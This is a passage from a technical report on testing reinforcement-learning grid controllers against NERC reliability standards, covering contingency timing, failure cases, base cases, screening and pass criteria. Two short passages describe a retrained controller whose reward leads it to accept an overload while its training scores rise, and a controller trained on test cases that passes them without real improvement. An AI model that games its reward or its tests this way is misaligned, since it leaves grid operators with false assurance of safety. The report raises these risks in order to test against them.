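If the controller acts without waiting for an operator, it belongs with the automatic controls in R3 Part 3.3 and R4 Part 4.3. The tester applies the contingency, simulates protection, lets faster devices such as tap changers respond, and then gives the controller the grid state at its next observation. An ordinary steady-state study calculates only the settled result, so the tester has to model the timing of these steps.

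The controller's response time includes the wait for the next observation, the computation, the transmission of the command and the response of the equipment. An agent that acts every five minutes gets about six moves within a half-hour emergency rating, but only some are useful. If a redispatch takes 10 minutes to complete, only those ordered at minutes 5, 10, 15 and 20 finish in time.

The stability simulation for an emergency controller needs realistic measurement and communication delays. A controller that performs well with instant measurements may act too late with a delay of a few tenths of a second.

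### Preventive action before a loss

A preventive controller changes the state from which every contingency starts. The tester runs it on the intact grid until it stops acting, saves the resulting dispatch and topology, and applies the contingency list to that state. If the controller responds differently in each of 20 base cases, a grid with 1,000 elements needs 20,000 simulations for the single losses alone. In these runs, the controller should be disabled after the loss to isolate the effect of its preventive action. If the deployed controller will also act after losses, the tester should repeat the runs with it enabled throughout.

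Preventive redispatch can conflict with the rules on firm service. Suppose the three lines carry 700 MW, too much for the grid to withstand the loss of one. A controller that cuts the transfer to 560 MW in advance makes the grid secure against that loss. But if the 700 MW is Firm Transmission Service, the controller has interrupted it while no equipment is out, which P0 prohibits without exception. After a first loss, planners could make a similar cut under footnote 9 if its conditions were met. Switching actions avoid this problem because they reroute power without curtailing transfers.

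### NERC and FERC on AI in grid operations

In its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, NERC favors the advisory role and says operators should keep the final decision. In a March 2026 slide presentation, Dziho likewise called AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators. Dziho's workflow has an operator review each result before anyone decides, and Dziho recommends fitting AI into existing NERC standards. Neither the white paper nor the presentation is binding on utilities.

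ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible loads. It also proposes an advisory role for machine learning in real-time operations, giving operators recommendations that include advice on load shedding in emergencies.

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a September 2025 white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected standards to lag behind adoption. They suggested that high-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and a manual mode.

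Recent regulatory work has mostly treated AI as a planning tool or a source of electricity demand. In FERC's *Energized 2026*, a commissioner proposes using AI to speed up the studies that new power plants need before they can connect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) covers FERC's order on computational loads such as data centers, for which NERC had committed to file new or modified standards by December 31, 2026. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes NERC's non-binding advice on the same loads. None of these documents sets rules for a controller that operates the grid.

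Relays and RAS already act without operators, faster than any person could, and NERC accepts this partly because engineers have reviewed in advance what these systems will do. A learned emergency controller could not wait for an operator either, so its best case for approval would be a similar review.

### PRC-012-2, the acceptance rule for Remedial Action Schemes

The closest existing acceptance rule is PRC-012-2, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). NERC's board adopted it in 2016, FERC approved it in 2017, and it took effect in the United States on January 1, 2021. Unlike TPL-001, it can keep a device out of service.

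Before putting a new or functionally modified RAS into service, its owner must send a description to the Reliability Coordinator, the organization that oversees grid reliability in real time over a wide area. The description covers the contingencies the scheme should remedy, its actions, logic and settings, and the effects of its failures. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review the scheme against a checklist, unless the parties agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator finds before the scheme can operate.

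The Planning Coordinator re-evaluates each scheme at least every five years. Owners must analyze every operation, and every failure to operate when expected, normally within 120 days. They must also run a functional test at least every six years.

In one PRC-012-2 test, the planner assumes that a single component malfunction triggers the scheme when it should not operate. The grid must then remain stable, without cascading, and flows and voltages must stay within limits. NERC notes that the worst result often occurs when the scheme takes all its programmed actions.

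Another test checks what happens when a scheme is needed but one of its components has failed. The grid must still meet the Table 1 requirements for the event the scheme was designed to handle. In NERC's example, a three-phase fault would make a power plant unstable, so a RAS trips one generating unit to keep the others in step. If a single relay failure can stop the RAS from tripping that unit, the plant becomes unstable and the grid fails P1. Owners can duplicate the relay, arrange to trip more generation than necessary, or rely on a backup action, which can be manual if operators have enough time.

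A scheme designed for an extreme event does not need such a backup, because Table 1 sets no performance requirement for such events. The scheme must still pass the test for unwanted operation.

Both tests exempt schemes that the Reliability Coordinator designates as limited impact. Such a scheme cannot cause or contribute to cascading, instability or voltage collapse, whether it operates by mistake or fails to operate. An example could be a scheme that sheds load to relieve a single overloaded line, if studies show that its failure would have only local consequences. The designation would be hard to justify for a learned controller that can switch lines across a whole region.

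### Whether a learned controller is a RAS

A learned controller that acts after a loss resembles a RAS, since both take corrective action automatically. NERC's supporting material lists shedding load or generation and reconfiguring the grid as typical RAS actions, and personal computers among the platforms that have successfully run RAS logic. It also covers schemes triggered by grid conditions rather than a specific contingency. A rule that activates the controller when rho exceeds 0.95 looks like the kind of predetermined condition that triggers a RAS.

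The action that follows is harder to fit into PRC-012-2, which requires the owner to document the action in advance and a reviewer to check that the logic matches actions to conditions. A neural network may choose among thousands of actions, depending on the state of the whole grid.

Whether a learned controller counts as a Remedial Action Scheme (RAS) probably depends on its role. An automatic controller that a planner relies on to meet P1 would most likely count. One that only advises operators probably would not, since NERC's glossary excludes automatic sequences that only an operator can start. The glossary also excludes some remote switching of capacitors for voltage regulation, and that exclusion might cover some learned voltage controllers. A preventive topology agent is the least clear case, because its work resembles routine dispatch. The utility should ask its Reliability Coordinator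 before designing the test, and it can apply the same tests even if the coordinator decides the controller is not a RAS.

NERC warns that a RAS that reconfigures the grid also changes fault currents, which can make the settings of nearby relays unsuitable. This part of the review matters especially for topology agents, because an agent that splits a substation could keep flows within limits but leave the relays unable to protect the lines properly. Power-flow simulations would not reveal this, so the tester has to check the relay settings against every arrangement the agent may create.

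### Failures to add to the list

PRC-012-2 provides a pattern for testing a learned controller's own failures. For each failure in the table below, the tester should run the relevant planning events with that failure in place.

| Failure | How to simulate it | Requirements that the grid should meet |
|---|---|---|
| No action when needed | Switch the controller off at the moment of the loss, but keep the effects of its earlier actions | Those of the planning event |
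| Wrong action | Force each permitted action on the intact grid, and force the worst ones after each loss | Intact grid: those of P1. After a loss: those of the planning event |
| Stale or missing measurements | Freeze the inputs at an earlier value, or blank out one substation, while the controller keeps running | Those of the planning event, or P0 if nothing has failed |
| Action only partly carried out | Omit one switching operation or one generator's response at a time, and stop multi-step actions after each step | Those of the planning event |
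| Retrained version that behaves differently | Repeat every test, including the failures above, and compare the actions of the two versions | Those that the old version had to meet |

A controller that stops acting can differ from the do-nothing baseline. It may have split a substation an hour earlier, and the next loss would then occur with the grid in an arrangement that no operator chose.

PRC-012-2 does not limit load loss from an unwanted action on the intact grid. NERC explains that a RAS may drop load only if Table 1 allows it for the contingency the scheme was designed for. This reasoning works less well for a general-purpose controller, because one that may shed load for P7 events could do so by mistake when no contingency has occurred. It is therefore safer to apply P1's limits on load shedding to the controller's unwanted actions.

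The number of possible wrong actions can be very large. In a substation with two buses and n connections, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide the connections between the buses, or 512 for ten connections. Restricting the controller to a fixed list of, say, 200 actions makes single errors manageable to test, but a faulty controller can err repeatedly, and six moves from that list allow 200⁶, or 64 trillion, sequences. A separate rule that blocks further moves until an operator confirms the first one would reduce the test to 200 cases for each starting state.

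Stale or missing data can have the same cause as the outage. In some P5 events the substation's only battery supply fails, and the equipment that reports measurements may lose power along with the relay. The tester should then blank out that substation's data in the same run.

The requirements for an event in which the controller also fails are debatable, but a line outage should still have to meet those of P1. The combination resembles P5, in which planners may shed load at 300 kV or below, but that leniency makes sense mainly if the two failures are independent and so rarely coincide. A line outage puts the grid in an unusual state, where a learned controller is more likely to err. PRC-012-2 also requires the system to meet the original event's requirements when a component of a RAS fails.

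Under PRC-012-2, an owner who changes a scheme's logic needs a new review unless the change only corrects existing errors. Changing a trigger level does not count as changing the logic, so in NERC's example an owner can lower the flow that arms a scheme from 500 MW to 450 MW without a review. By analogy, a utility might lower an agent's activation threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 without one, although the agent would then act more often and in states that nobody tested. Retraining does change the logic. A developer could say it only corrects an error, but new weights can also change the response in states where the old version was right.

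ERCOT expects models to need continuous tuning because the grid keeps changing. A utility that retrains every month cannot wait up to four months for each review. It could freeze the weights between reviews, or agree with the Reliability Coordinator on a shorter review for versions that pass the full set of tests. A controller that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to approve. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to have vendors adjust their products. A utility that buys a controller should at least have a contract that lets it refuse an update until it has repeated the tests.

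### One P1 event with each failure

Suppose the controller in the three-line example acts automatically and the utility relies on it to meet P1. One line fails at minute 0 while the transfer is 600 MW. At minute 5 the controller orders 40 MW from the city plant, which delivers it by minute 15. Each remaining line then carries 280 MW, and the event passes.

If the controller takes no action, the lines stay at 300 MW each and exceed their rating after minute 30. Suppose an alarm sounds if flows have not started to fall by minute 10. The operator takes 8 minutes to order the redispatch, which finishes at minute 28, two minutes before the limit, so the grid passes. If the plant could raise its output by only 3 MW a minute, the redispatch would finish after minute 31 and the grid would fail.

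**Wrong action.** If the controller opens a second line, the last one will probably trip too. A rule against opening either remaining line prevents this, but the controller can still make other errors. Suppose it lowers the city plant's output by 40 MW, which raises the transfer to 640 MW and puts 320 MW on each line. After the alarm, the operator has to move 80 MW, starting at minute 18 and finishing at minute 38. The grid fails unless another rule blocks orders that add flow to an overloaded line.

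Suppose the measurements go stale just after the loss, with the readings frozen at 300 MW per line. The controller orders 40 MW at minute 5 and another 40 MW at minute 10, which uses up the city plant's 80 MW of spare capacity. At minute 15 the actual flows are back at 280 MW, but the frozen readings still show an overload. If the controller may shed load, it now disconnects 40 MW of customers unnecessarily, and the grid fails P1. The controller needs a check that stops it when readings do not change after its actions.

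**Partial action.** The city plant stalls after raising its output by 20 MW, leaving 290 MW on each line. The alarm does not sound at minute 10 because the flows have started to fall. With correct readings at minute 15, the controller can still order the missing 20 MW from another plant. If it keeps sending orders to the stalled plant, the grid fails at minute 30. An alarm that compared the flows with the 280 MW target would have warned the operator.

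The developer retrains the controller with a higher penalty for redispatch costs in the reward. The new version orders only 30 MW, because in training a slight overload lowers its reward less than another 10 MW of redispatch would. Each line settles at 285 MW, a rho of 1.02, and the grid fails P1. The new version can still earn a higher average reward than the old one, so the training results would show an improvement.

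## Building the base cases and the contingency list

Planners already have base cases and contingency lists that a tester can start from. But planners choose their cases to find where the grid needs reinforcement. A tester needs many more cases, including easy ones, to find where a controller makes mistakes.

### Base cases from the planning standards

TPL-001-5.1 requires at least seven base cases for steady-state studies, counting one variation on each of the three near-term cases. Stability studies need at least four: a near-term peak case, a near-term off-peak case and one variation on each. NERC lets planners choose what to vary, such as load, transfers between regions or the dates when new lines enter service. The variation must be credible and large enough to change the system's response measurably.

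Planners must also study known outages, such as a line that will be out of service while its owner rebuilds it. They select these outages under a documented procedure and cannot exclude one just because it is short. For each selected outage, they simulate P0 and P1 at the load they expect during the outage. If a utility has no spare for a transformer that would take a year or more to replace, planners study the grid without that transformer in P0, P1 and P2. These cases start with equipment missing, so they resemble a controller's working conditions more closely than the seven basic cases do.

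A newer NERC standard, TPL-008-1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, adds cases for extreme heat and cold. All Planning Coordinators in a zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event. They must consider at least 40 years of temperature data, and each event must be among the 20 most extreme by the zone's three-day average of daily highs or lows. Planners build a base case for each event and one variation of each case, and repeat the assessment at least every five years.

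TPL-008-1 covers only P0, P1 and P7, with contingencies at 200 kV and above, and its limits are looser than those in TPL-001. Planners may interrupt Firm Transmission Service in P0, so a preventive controller that cuts a firm transfer before anything fails could pass the heat case but fail P0 under TPL-001. In the two benchmark cases, planners may rely on load shedding in P1 but must document the alternatives they considered. Testers should therefore score these cases separately from the TPL-001 cases.

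In February, FERC (2025) approved the standard and encouraged planners to comply early. Coyne lists April 2028 as the deadline for building the cases and April 2030 for the first studies. Many utilities may not have these cases yet, so a tester may have to build them.

Heat also lowers line ratings. If a line rated at 280 MW can carry only 260 MW on the hottest day, a controller that still divides the flow by 280 calculates a rho of 0.93 when the line is at its limit. The tester has to check that the controller's ratings match those in the base case.

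### Everyday states and the operators' contingencies

A real-time controller works every hour of the year, mostly at moderate load. Some equipment is nearly always out for maintenance, which utilities tend to schedule in mild seasons when the remaining lines have spare capacity. The test therefore needs ordinary operating states, and the best source is the utility's own archive of grid states. Control centers use measurements to estimate the state of the whole grid every few minutes, and a year of saved hourly estimates provides 8,760 base cases with actual dispatch, maintenance and switching.

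Archived states also supply inputs that planning cases lack. For *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a topology agent in Grid2Op on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Each observation had 4,295 features, including maintenance schedules and the waiting times before equipment may switch again. If a tester fills missing inputs with zeros, the controller may respond to a situation that could never occur. Grid2Op's data for this grid cannot replace the archive, because they assume an electricity mix expected for 2050, with fossil fuels providing less than 3 percent of generation.

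Operators use a different contingency list from planners. In the United States, each Reliability Coordinator must set out the list for its area under FAC-011-4, NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024. The list must include the loss of any single generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole. The coordinator decides whether to add other events, including multiple losses that planners have identified, so a stuck breaker or the loss of circuits on a shared tower may be on the list in one area but not in another.

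The pass criteria also differ between planning and operations. In operations, flows must be within emergency ratings and voltages within emergency limits after a single loss. For the multiple losses that the coordinator adds, the grid only has to avoid instability, cascading and uncontrolled separation. An overload after the loss of two circuits on one tower fails P7 in a planning study, but it is acceptable in operations if it causes none of these. Operators may plan on manual load shedding only after they have made every other available adjustment.

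The operators' list has no equivalent of P6 because operators start from the grid as it is. If one of the three lines in the earlier example is out for maintenance, they treat the remaining two as the normal state and apply the single-loss test to them. If one of those fails, the last line could carry 320 MW on its emergency rating, so the transfer must stay at or below 320 MW all day. A controller that has only seen planning cases with all three lines in service may treat 500 MW as routine.

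NERC is also revising this standard. According to Mali (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*, the project brings the behavior of inverter-based plants into operational assessments and real-time monitoring. NERC's August draft of the *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) scheduled drafting to end in October 2026 and listed artificial intelligence tools among the main subjects of standards work over the next three years.

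A tester can combine the two lists by running the planning events on the planning cases and the operators' events on the archived states. Contingencies on neighboring grids belong in both lists, since TPL-001 requires planners to include those that may affect their own system.

### The model each category needs

Most planning software can represent a grid as buses joined by lines and transformers. This bus-and-line model is enough for the steady-state part of most P1, P3 and P6 events, because each loss removes one branch or one generator. The tester still has to check where the breakers are, because if there is no breaker between a transformer and the line it connects to, a fault on either one disconnects both.

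P2 and P4 contingencies need a model that includes every breaker and switch. The software starts at the faulted equipment, follows closed switches outward, and stops at each breaker that opens. Everything it reaches is out of service. For a stuck breaker, it continues through that breaker to the next breakers that open.

For example, suppose lines A and B connect to bus 1 of a substation, lines C and D connect to bus 2, and a closed bus-tie breaker joins the buses. If A has a fault and its breaker sticks, the search crosses to bus 1 and stops at the breakers for B and the bus tie, so the grid loses A and B. If a controller has moved C to bus 1, the same fault and stuck breaker remove A, B and C. With the bus tie closed, a bus-and-line model represents both arrangements as the same single node with four lines.

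P5 events require a list of the protection components that have no backup and, for each one, the remote breakers that would eventually open and how long they would take. Engineers usually keep this information in separate protection software. P7 events require a record of which circuits share towers and for how many miles. The record must also show each circuit's position on the tower, because P7 covers only adjacent circuits. If three circuits hang one above another, the top and middle circuits form a P7 pair, as do the middle and bottom, but the top and bottom do not. Losing all three is an extreme event.

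The stability simulations for every category need dynamic models of generators, their controls, relays and customers' motors. TPL-001 also requires these simulations to include automatic reclosing within one second where utilities use it. If the fault is still there when a breaker recloses, the short circuit disturbs the grid a second time.

Grid2Op, the usual research simulator, covers a small part of this test suite. It calculates only power flows and gives each substation two buses, without individual breakers. According to Hassouna and colleagues, an episode ends immediately if a generator or load is disconnected. An ordinary P1 generator loss therefore counts as a total failure, and so does Consequential Load Loss, which Table 1 accepts. Grid2Op also disconnects a line that stays above 100 percent of its limit for three consecutive steps, or about 15 minutes. If the tester enters the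 normal rating as the limit, a line with a half-hour emergency rating trips too early.

PowSyBl, an open-source library for grid analysis, comes closer to a planning study. Jendrian (2026) described using it to train reinforcement learning agents on a breaker-level model of an extra-high-voltage benchmark grid. The agents operate breakers and disconnectors, and PowSyBl applies their actions within its own N-1 analysis, so training and assessment use the same calculation. The abstract for Jendrian's conference talk includes no results.

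Commercial planning programs such as PSS/E and PowerWorld run contingency lists and stability simulations. A tester would use their scripting interfaces to insert the controller between the steps of a run.

| Events | Data needed beyond a bus-and-line model | Grid2Op | PowSyBl | Commercial planning programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P6, line losses | None in most cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P1 and P3, generator losses | Rules for which plants replace the lost output | No, the episode ends | Yes | Yes |
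| P2 and P4 | Breakers and switches in each substation | No | Yes, with a breaker-level model | Yes, from a breaker-level model or a prepared list |
| P5 | Components without a backup, and what remote relays disconnect | No | From a prepared list | From a prepared list |
| P7 | Circuits that share towers | Only as two line losses entered by hand | From a prepared list | From a prepared list |
| Faults in any category | Dynamic models | No | Needs a separate dynamic simulator | Yes |

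### Checking the model against real events

Passing these tests on an inaccurate model is weak evidence that a controller will work on the real grid. NERC's standard for checking planning models is MOD-033. Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) reports that FERC approved the latest version, MOD-033-3, on February 19, 2026. At least once every 24 months, each Planning Coordinator must compare its power-flow model with actual system behavior and its dynamic model with a real local event, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Reliability Coordinators and transmission operators must supply the measurements.

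These comparisons cover only conditions that have occurred. A topology agent may split substations in ways no operator has, and a model that matched last summer's measurements may be wrong for those arrangements. Training can make the problem worse. If the model overstates how much power one line can take over from another, reinforcement learning will favor actions that rely on that line, because they earn high rewards in simulation.

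Testers can reduce this risk by training on one model and testing on another, and by replaying real disturbances from the archive. They first run the replay without the controller and compare it with the recorded flows and voltages. If the results match, they run it again with the controller on. They cannot check this second run against the recording, because it doesn't show how the grid would have responded to the controller's actions.

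### Counting the runs

The grid that Hassouna and colleagues used has 186 lines, so there are 186 single line losses and 186 × 185, or 34,410, ordered pairs of losses in sequence. A conventional study without adjustments between the losses needs only half as many pairs, but a learned controller has to be tested on each pair in both orders.

Over 8,760 hourly states, there are about 1.6 million single line losses and about 301 million ordered pairs of line losses. The grid also has 62 generators, so the line and generator losses in P3 add another 15,314 sequences for each state.

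At an assumed tenth of a second per power flow, a single processor core would finish the 1.6 million single losses in about 45 hours. The pairs would take almost a year, or about eight hours on 1,000 cores. These times are for the do-nothing baseline. If the controller makes six moves after each loss and simulates ten candidate actions before every move, it needs 66 power flows after the second loss alone, and the pairs would take about 23 days on 1,000 cores.

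Testers can simulate each first loss and the controller's adjustments once, save the result, and start all 185 second losses from there. This is valid only if the controller always responds to the same observation in the same way.

Stability simulations are much slower than steady-state ones. At one minute each, the single losses would take about three years on one core, and the pairs nearly 600 years. A tester can therefore run all the single losses in a steady-state model but must choose which pairs and fault simulations to run.

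### Screening and what it misses

Planners reduce the number of full simulations by screening, which estimates the result of every contingency with a quick approximation and passes on only the worrying ones. A common method uses the fact that line flows respond almost linearly to an outage. Let f_m and f_k be the flows on lines m and k, and let L_mk be the share of line k's flow that moves to line m when k opens. After the loss of k, the flow on m is approximately

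f_m + L_mk f_k.

With three identical lines carrying 200 MW each, L is one half, and each remaining line carries 200 + 100 = 300 MW.

For the loss of two lines, k and l, the flow that each would carry if only the other had failed has to be calculated first, with an allowance for what they pass back and forth:

F_k = f_k + L_kl F_l and F_l = f_l + L_lk F_k.

The flow on line m is then f_m + L_mk F_k + L_ml F_l. In the example, F = 200 + F/2, so F is 400 MW for each lost line, and the remaining line carries 200 + 200 + 200 = 600 MW. If the two equations have no unique solution, the pair of outages has cut the grid in two.

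A computer can check all 34,410 pairs this way in seconds, and planners then run a full power flow for those whose predicted loading exceeds, say, 90 percent. The approximation ignores voltage and reactive power, so it can miss a voltage collapse even when flows are acceptable. It also omits the lines and generators that protection would disconnect next.

Screening can also miss failures caused by a learned controller, because it estimates what happens if nobody acts. Suppose a line loss leaves the highest loading at 92 percent, and the tester's cutoff is 95 percent. The screening drops the case as harmless, but a controller with a threshold of 90 percent would act, and its action might overload another line.

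Testers can instead screen cases by whether the controller acts. For each case, they run one full power flow after the loss and record the controller's response. The full power flow is necessary because the controller needs voltages that the quick method does not provide. Any case where the controller acts goes to full simulation, regardless of loading, while the others match the baseline and need no second run.

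Testers should not assume that a controller is idle below its threshold. The agents that Hassouna and colleagues tested intervened when loading exceeded 90 percent, but below that level they still returned split substations to their original arrangement if this did not push any line above 80 percent. A test limited to overloads would miss this switching during quiet hours.

### Why surviving the worst case is not enough

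Under R3 Part 3.4 and R4 Part 4.4 of TPL-001-5.1, planners need to simulate only the Table 1 planning events that they expect to have more severe impacts, and they must record their reasons. Similarly, footnote 2 lets them study a three-phase or double line-to-ground fault in place of a single line-to-ground fault. TPL-008-1 contains both provisions, and FAC-011-4 lets coordinators test whichever type of fault is more severe.

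All of them assume that a grid that survives the worse case also survives the milder one. This is usually safe for a grid with fixed equipment. If the lines can carry the flows at 600 MW after an outage, they can carry the smaller flows at 480 MW.

With a controller in the loop, the result depends on both the event and the action. Suppose the grid passes severe event X when the controller takes action A. The grid would probably also pass the milder event Y with the same action. But the controller observes different conditions in Y and may take action B or do nothing, and no test has covered Y with that response.

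The three-line example shows how this can happen. The developer has trained a neural network to leave the grid able to survive the next loss, and has added a 90 percent activation threshold like the one Hassouna and colleagues used. The threshold is based on the normal rating of 280 MW, so the network acts only when a line carries more than 252 MW. It then uses spare generation near the city to cut the transfer to 320 MW, the emergency rating of one line. The tester runs a P6 event, in which one line fails, the controller has an hour to adjust, and a second line fails.

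| Transfer at the start | Each line after the first loss | Rho | Controller's response | Last line after the second loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 300 MW | 1.07 | Cuts the transfer to 320 MW | 320 MW | Pass |
| 520 MW | 260 MW | 0.93 | Cuts the transfer to 320 MW | 320 MW | Pass |
| 480 MW | 240 MW | 0.86 | None | 480 MW | Fail |
| 300 MW | 150 MW | 0.54 | None | 300 MW | Pass |

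A planner who ranked the cases by severity would simulate 600 MW, record a pass, and skip the rest. But the grid fails at every transfer above 320 MW and up to 504 MW. At 480 MW, the last line carries one and a half times its emergency rating, so it would trip before anyone could shed load. This failure is also harder to notice in advance, because after the first loss nothing is overloaded and no alarm sounds.

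Footnote 2, which accepts a passing three-phase study as evidence that the single line-to-ground case also passes, can fail in the same way. An emergency controller might trip one of a power plant's two generating units when it detects a dangerous fault. During a three-phase fault with a stuck breaker, the voltage nearly disappears, the controller trips one unit, and the other stays in step. A single line-to-ground fault at the same place lowers the voltage much less. If the controller does not detect the danger, both units stay connected and may slip out of step, and the swings could open healthy lines. That would be a P4 failure even though the grid passed the three-phase test. The footnote matters most in P2, P4, P5 and P7, where most of the required faults are single line-to-ground.

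A learned controller's switching points are harder to test than the thresholds of ordinary automatic devices, which planners have worked with for decades. A RAS that arms at 500 MW does nothing at 490 MW, but its owner has documented the threshold, so an engineer can test just above and just below it. A neural network that depends on thousands of inputs can change its action at many points that nobody has written down, even if the controller also has a documented threshold.

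### Finding the failures in milder cases

The list of severe events is still a useful minimum, and TPL-001 allows additions to it. The extra cases should cover ordinary conditions, the points where the controller changes its action, and conditions that a deliberate search finds.

For ordinary conditions, the tester draws random pairs of archived states and contingencies, regardless of severity. Cases where the highest loading after a loss is between 80 and 100 percent should get extra samples, because thresholds like those described above fall there. The number of samples depends on how small a failure rate the utility needs to rule out, which is part of the acceptance decision.

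To find switching points, the tester changes one quantity in steps and watches the controller's action. In the example, raising the transfer from 320 to 600 MW in steps of 20 MW takes 15 runs. The controller does nothing up to 500 MW and acts from 520 MW. Five more runs, each halving the remaining interval, locate the change to within 1 MW. The tester then runs the full event on either side of that point. The steps come first because halving alone finds one switching point and may skip others. Because the controller has thousands of inputs, the tester can vary only a few quantities this way, such as total load, wind output, the transfer between two regions and the time between losses.

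A search uses each result to choose the next case. The tester needs a score for how close a run came to failing, such as the smallest percentage margin to any flow or voltage limit. The program starts from the sampled cases with the smallest margins, changes the load, dispatch or timing slightly, and keeps each change that reduces the margin. The score can jump wherever the controller switches actions, so the search should restart from many different cases. It should also stay within conditions that could occur, as TPL-001 requires of planners' own variations, because otherwise it will find failures at impossible combinations such as full solar output at midnight.

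Each failure needs a rerun in the most detailed model available, with and without the controller. If the grid fails only with the controller, the controller caused the failure. If the grid fails both ways but an operator could have prevented the failure, as at 480 MW, the controller didn't do something the utility was relying on it to do. If no available adjustment would have helped, the grid needs a Corrective Action Plan.

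Developers will want to train on the failures that testers find. This can remove those failures and move the switching points, so testers have to repeat the sampling and the search on the new version. Testers should withhold some cases from developers, because a controller trained on all the test cases could pass them without having improved on any others.

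## Running the single and overlapping outage tests

For each event on the list, the tester removes equipment from the base case and checks whether the grid still serves its load within limits. The main tool is the power flow, a calculation that finds the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line for a given load, dispatch and topology. An ordinary steady-state study needs only one or two power flows per event, but a controller acts over several minutes, so the tester has to solve the power flow repeatedly and track the elapsed time.

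This example uses a town with 300 MW of load and is separate from the three-line system in earlier sections. Three equal parallel lines feed the town, and a local plant produces 30 MW of its 150 MW maximum. Each line has a normal rating of 120 MW and a 30-minute emergency rating of 150 MW. With everything in service, the town imports 270 MW and each line carries 90 MW. The controller observes the grid every five minutes and can change the plant's output.

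### Procedure for a single loss

1. Solve the base case, let the controller run until it stops acting, and check flows and voltages against the normal limits. This is the P0 test. Save the load at every bus.
2. Remove the failed element and everything that protection would disconnect with it. Record the customers who lose supply at this point as Consequential Load Loss.
3. Solve the power flow with slow devices locked, which shows the grid in the first seconds. Trip any line above its relay limit and any generator whose voltage is outside its range, and solve again until nothing more trips.
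4. Release the tap changers and other automatic devices that would have moved by the controller's first observation, and solve again.
5. Move the clock to that observation. Give the controller the grid state, apply its action only as fast as the equipment can carry it out, and solve again. Repeat at every later observation.
6. Check loadings, voltages and load served after every solution. Continue past the end of the emergency rating, until the controller has settled.

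For step 3, the *TPL-001-4 Standard Application Guide* (Erichsen, Kempf and colleagues, 2015) suggests comparing the loading of each overloaded line with the loading at which its relays would open it. If a generator's owner has not supplied its trip voltages, the guide suggests assuming 90 and 110 percent of nominal. The guide covers the previous version of the standard, but TPL-001-5.1 has the same requirement.

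Under ISO New England's *Transmission Planning Technical Guide* (2026), planners lock tap changers in step 3 and free them in step 4. Phase-shifting transformers and switched capacitors stay locked in both. A typical tap changer waits 30 seconds and then takes about five seconds per step, so a 5 percent correction in eight steps takes about 70 seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes therefore observes the grid after the tap changers have finished.

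Tap changers restore the voltage at customers' sites, which raises the current the load draws and can lower the voltage on the transmission lines. A case that passes at step 3 may therefore fail at step 4.

If a capacitor would fix low voltage after a loss, ISO New England requires that operators be able to switch it in beforehand without causing a violation. In a simulator that leaves capacitors unlocked, a learned voltage controller could switch one in after the loss and pass, even though planners give no credit for the same action by an operator. The tester should check the local planner's convention before accepting such a pass.

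### Pass conditions

Let F_i(t) be the flow on line i at time t after the loss, R_i its normal rating, and E_i its emergency rating, which holds for T_i minutes. Let M_i be the number of minutes the line has spent above R_i. Every line still in service must meet two conditions:

F_i(t) ≤ E_i at all times

M_i ≤ T_i

The count M_i returns to zero only after the line has stayed within its normal rating long enough to cool. The owner has to supply this cooling time. If a line has several emergency ratings, the tester applies the same two conditions to each rating and its duration.

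For every bus b, let V_b(t) be the voltage and V_b(0) the voltage just before the loss. With d as the largest acceptable deviation:

V_min ≤ V_b(t) ≤ V_max

|V_b(t) − V_b(0)| / V_b(0) ≤ d

For load, let D be the total before the event, C the Consequential Load Loss, and S(t) the load still served. The Non-Consequential Load Loss L must stay within the limit for the category:

L(t) = D − C − S(t) ≤ L_max

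L_max is zero for P1 and P3, except for load shedding already approved under footnote 12. The software should keep voltage-sensitive load connected. A run fails if it has no solution or if uncontrolled islanding or cascading occurs, regardless of its other results.

The voltage limits may change during the run. For most 115 kV buses, ISO New England accepts voltages as low as 90 percent of nominal before the tap changers move and requires at least 95 percent afterward. A bus at 93 percent passes at step 3 but fails if it is still at 93 percent at step 4.

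After a second loss, the test result also depends on the voltage from which the deviation is measured. CAISO (2017), which operates most of California's grid, limited the deviation to 8 percent in P1 and P3, and in P3 measured it from the voltage after the first loss and the adjustments. Suppose a bus starts at 102 percent of nominal, settles at 98 percent after the first loss, and falls to 92 percent after the second. The drop from 98 percent is about 6 percent, which passes. Software that measured from 102 percent would find a drop of almost 10 percent and wrongly report a failure.

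Many planning studies check only the first flow condition. ITC Holdings (2025), which owns transmission companies in Michigan and the Midwest, applies normal ratings in P0 and emergency ratings of a suitable duration in the other categories. *Reliability Criteria for System Planning* (2023), from the western utility PacifiCorp, allows short-duration emergency ratings where operators need time for their next steps. For a test of a controller, the time condition is at least as important, because it shows whether the controller completed those steps.

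### One line fails

When one line fails, the other two carry 135 MW each. That is 90 percent of the emergency rating and 113 percent of the normal rating, so the first condition holds and timing starts. If nobody acts, M reaches 30 minutes with both lines still above their normal rating, and the grid fails P1.

Suppose the controller raises the plant from 30 to 60 MW. Imports fall to 240 MW, each line carries 120 MW, and the grid passes as long as the plant reaches 60 MW within 30 minutes. Disconnecting 30 MW of customers would also bring each line to 120 MW, but L would be 30 MW, which P1 does not allow.

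ITC Holdings requires an adjustment to bring the flow below 95 percent of the applicable rating, so a line at exactly 100 percent would fail. If the normal rating applies, each line must carry less than 114 MW, so the plant must raise its output by more than 42 MW, to above 72 MW, instead of by 30 MW. The company also limits planned redispatch to 600 MW and allows planners to remove at most one line or transformer when they reconfigure the grid. A topology agent that opens two lines to relieve a third would exceed the limit on removals even if every flow ended up within its rating.

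ITC Holdings has also ruled out new Remedial Action Schemes on its Michigan and Midwest systems. If a learned controller counted as one, the utility could not use it there even after it passed every test.

### A second line fails

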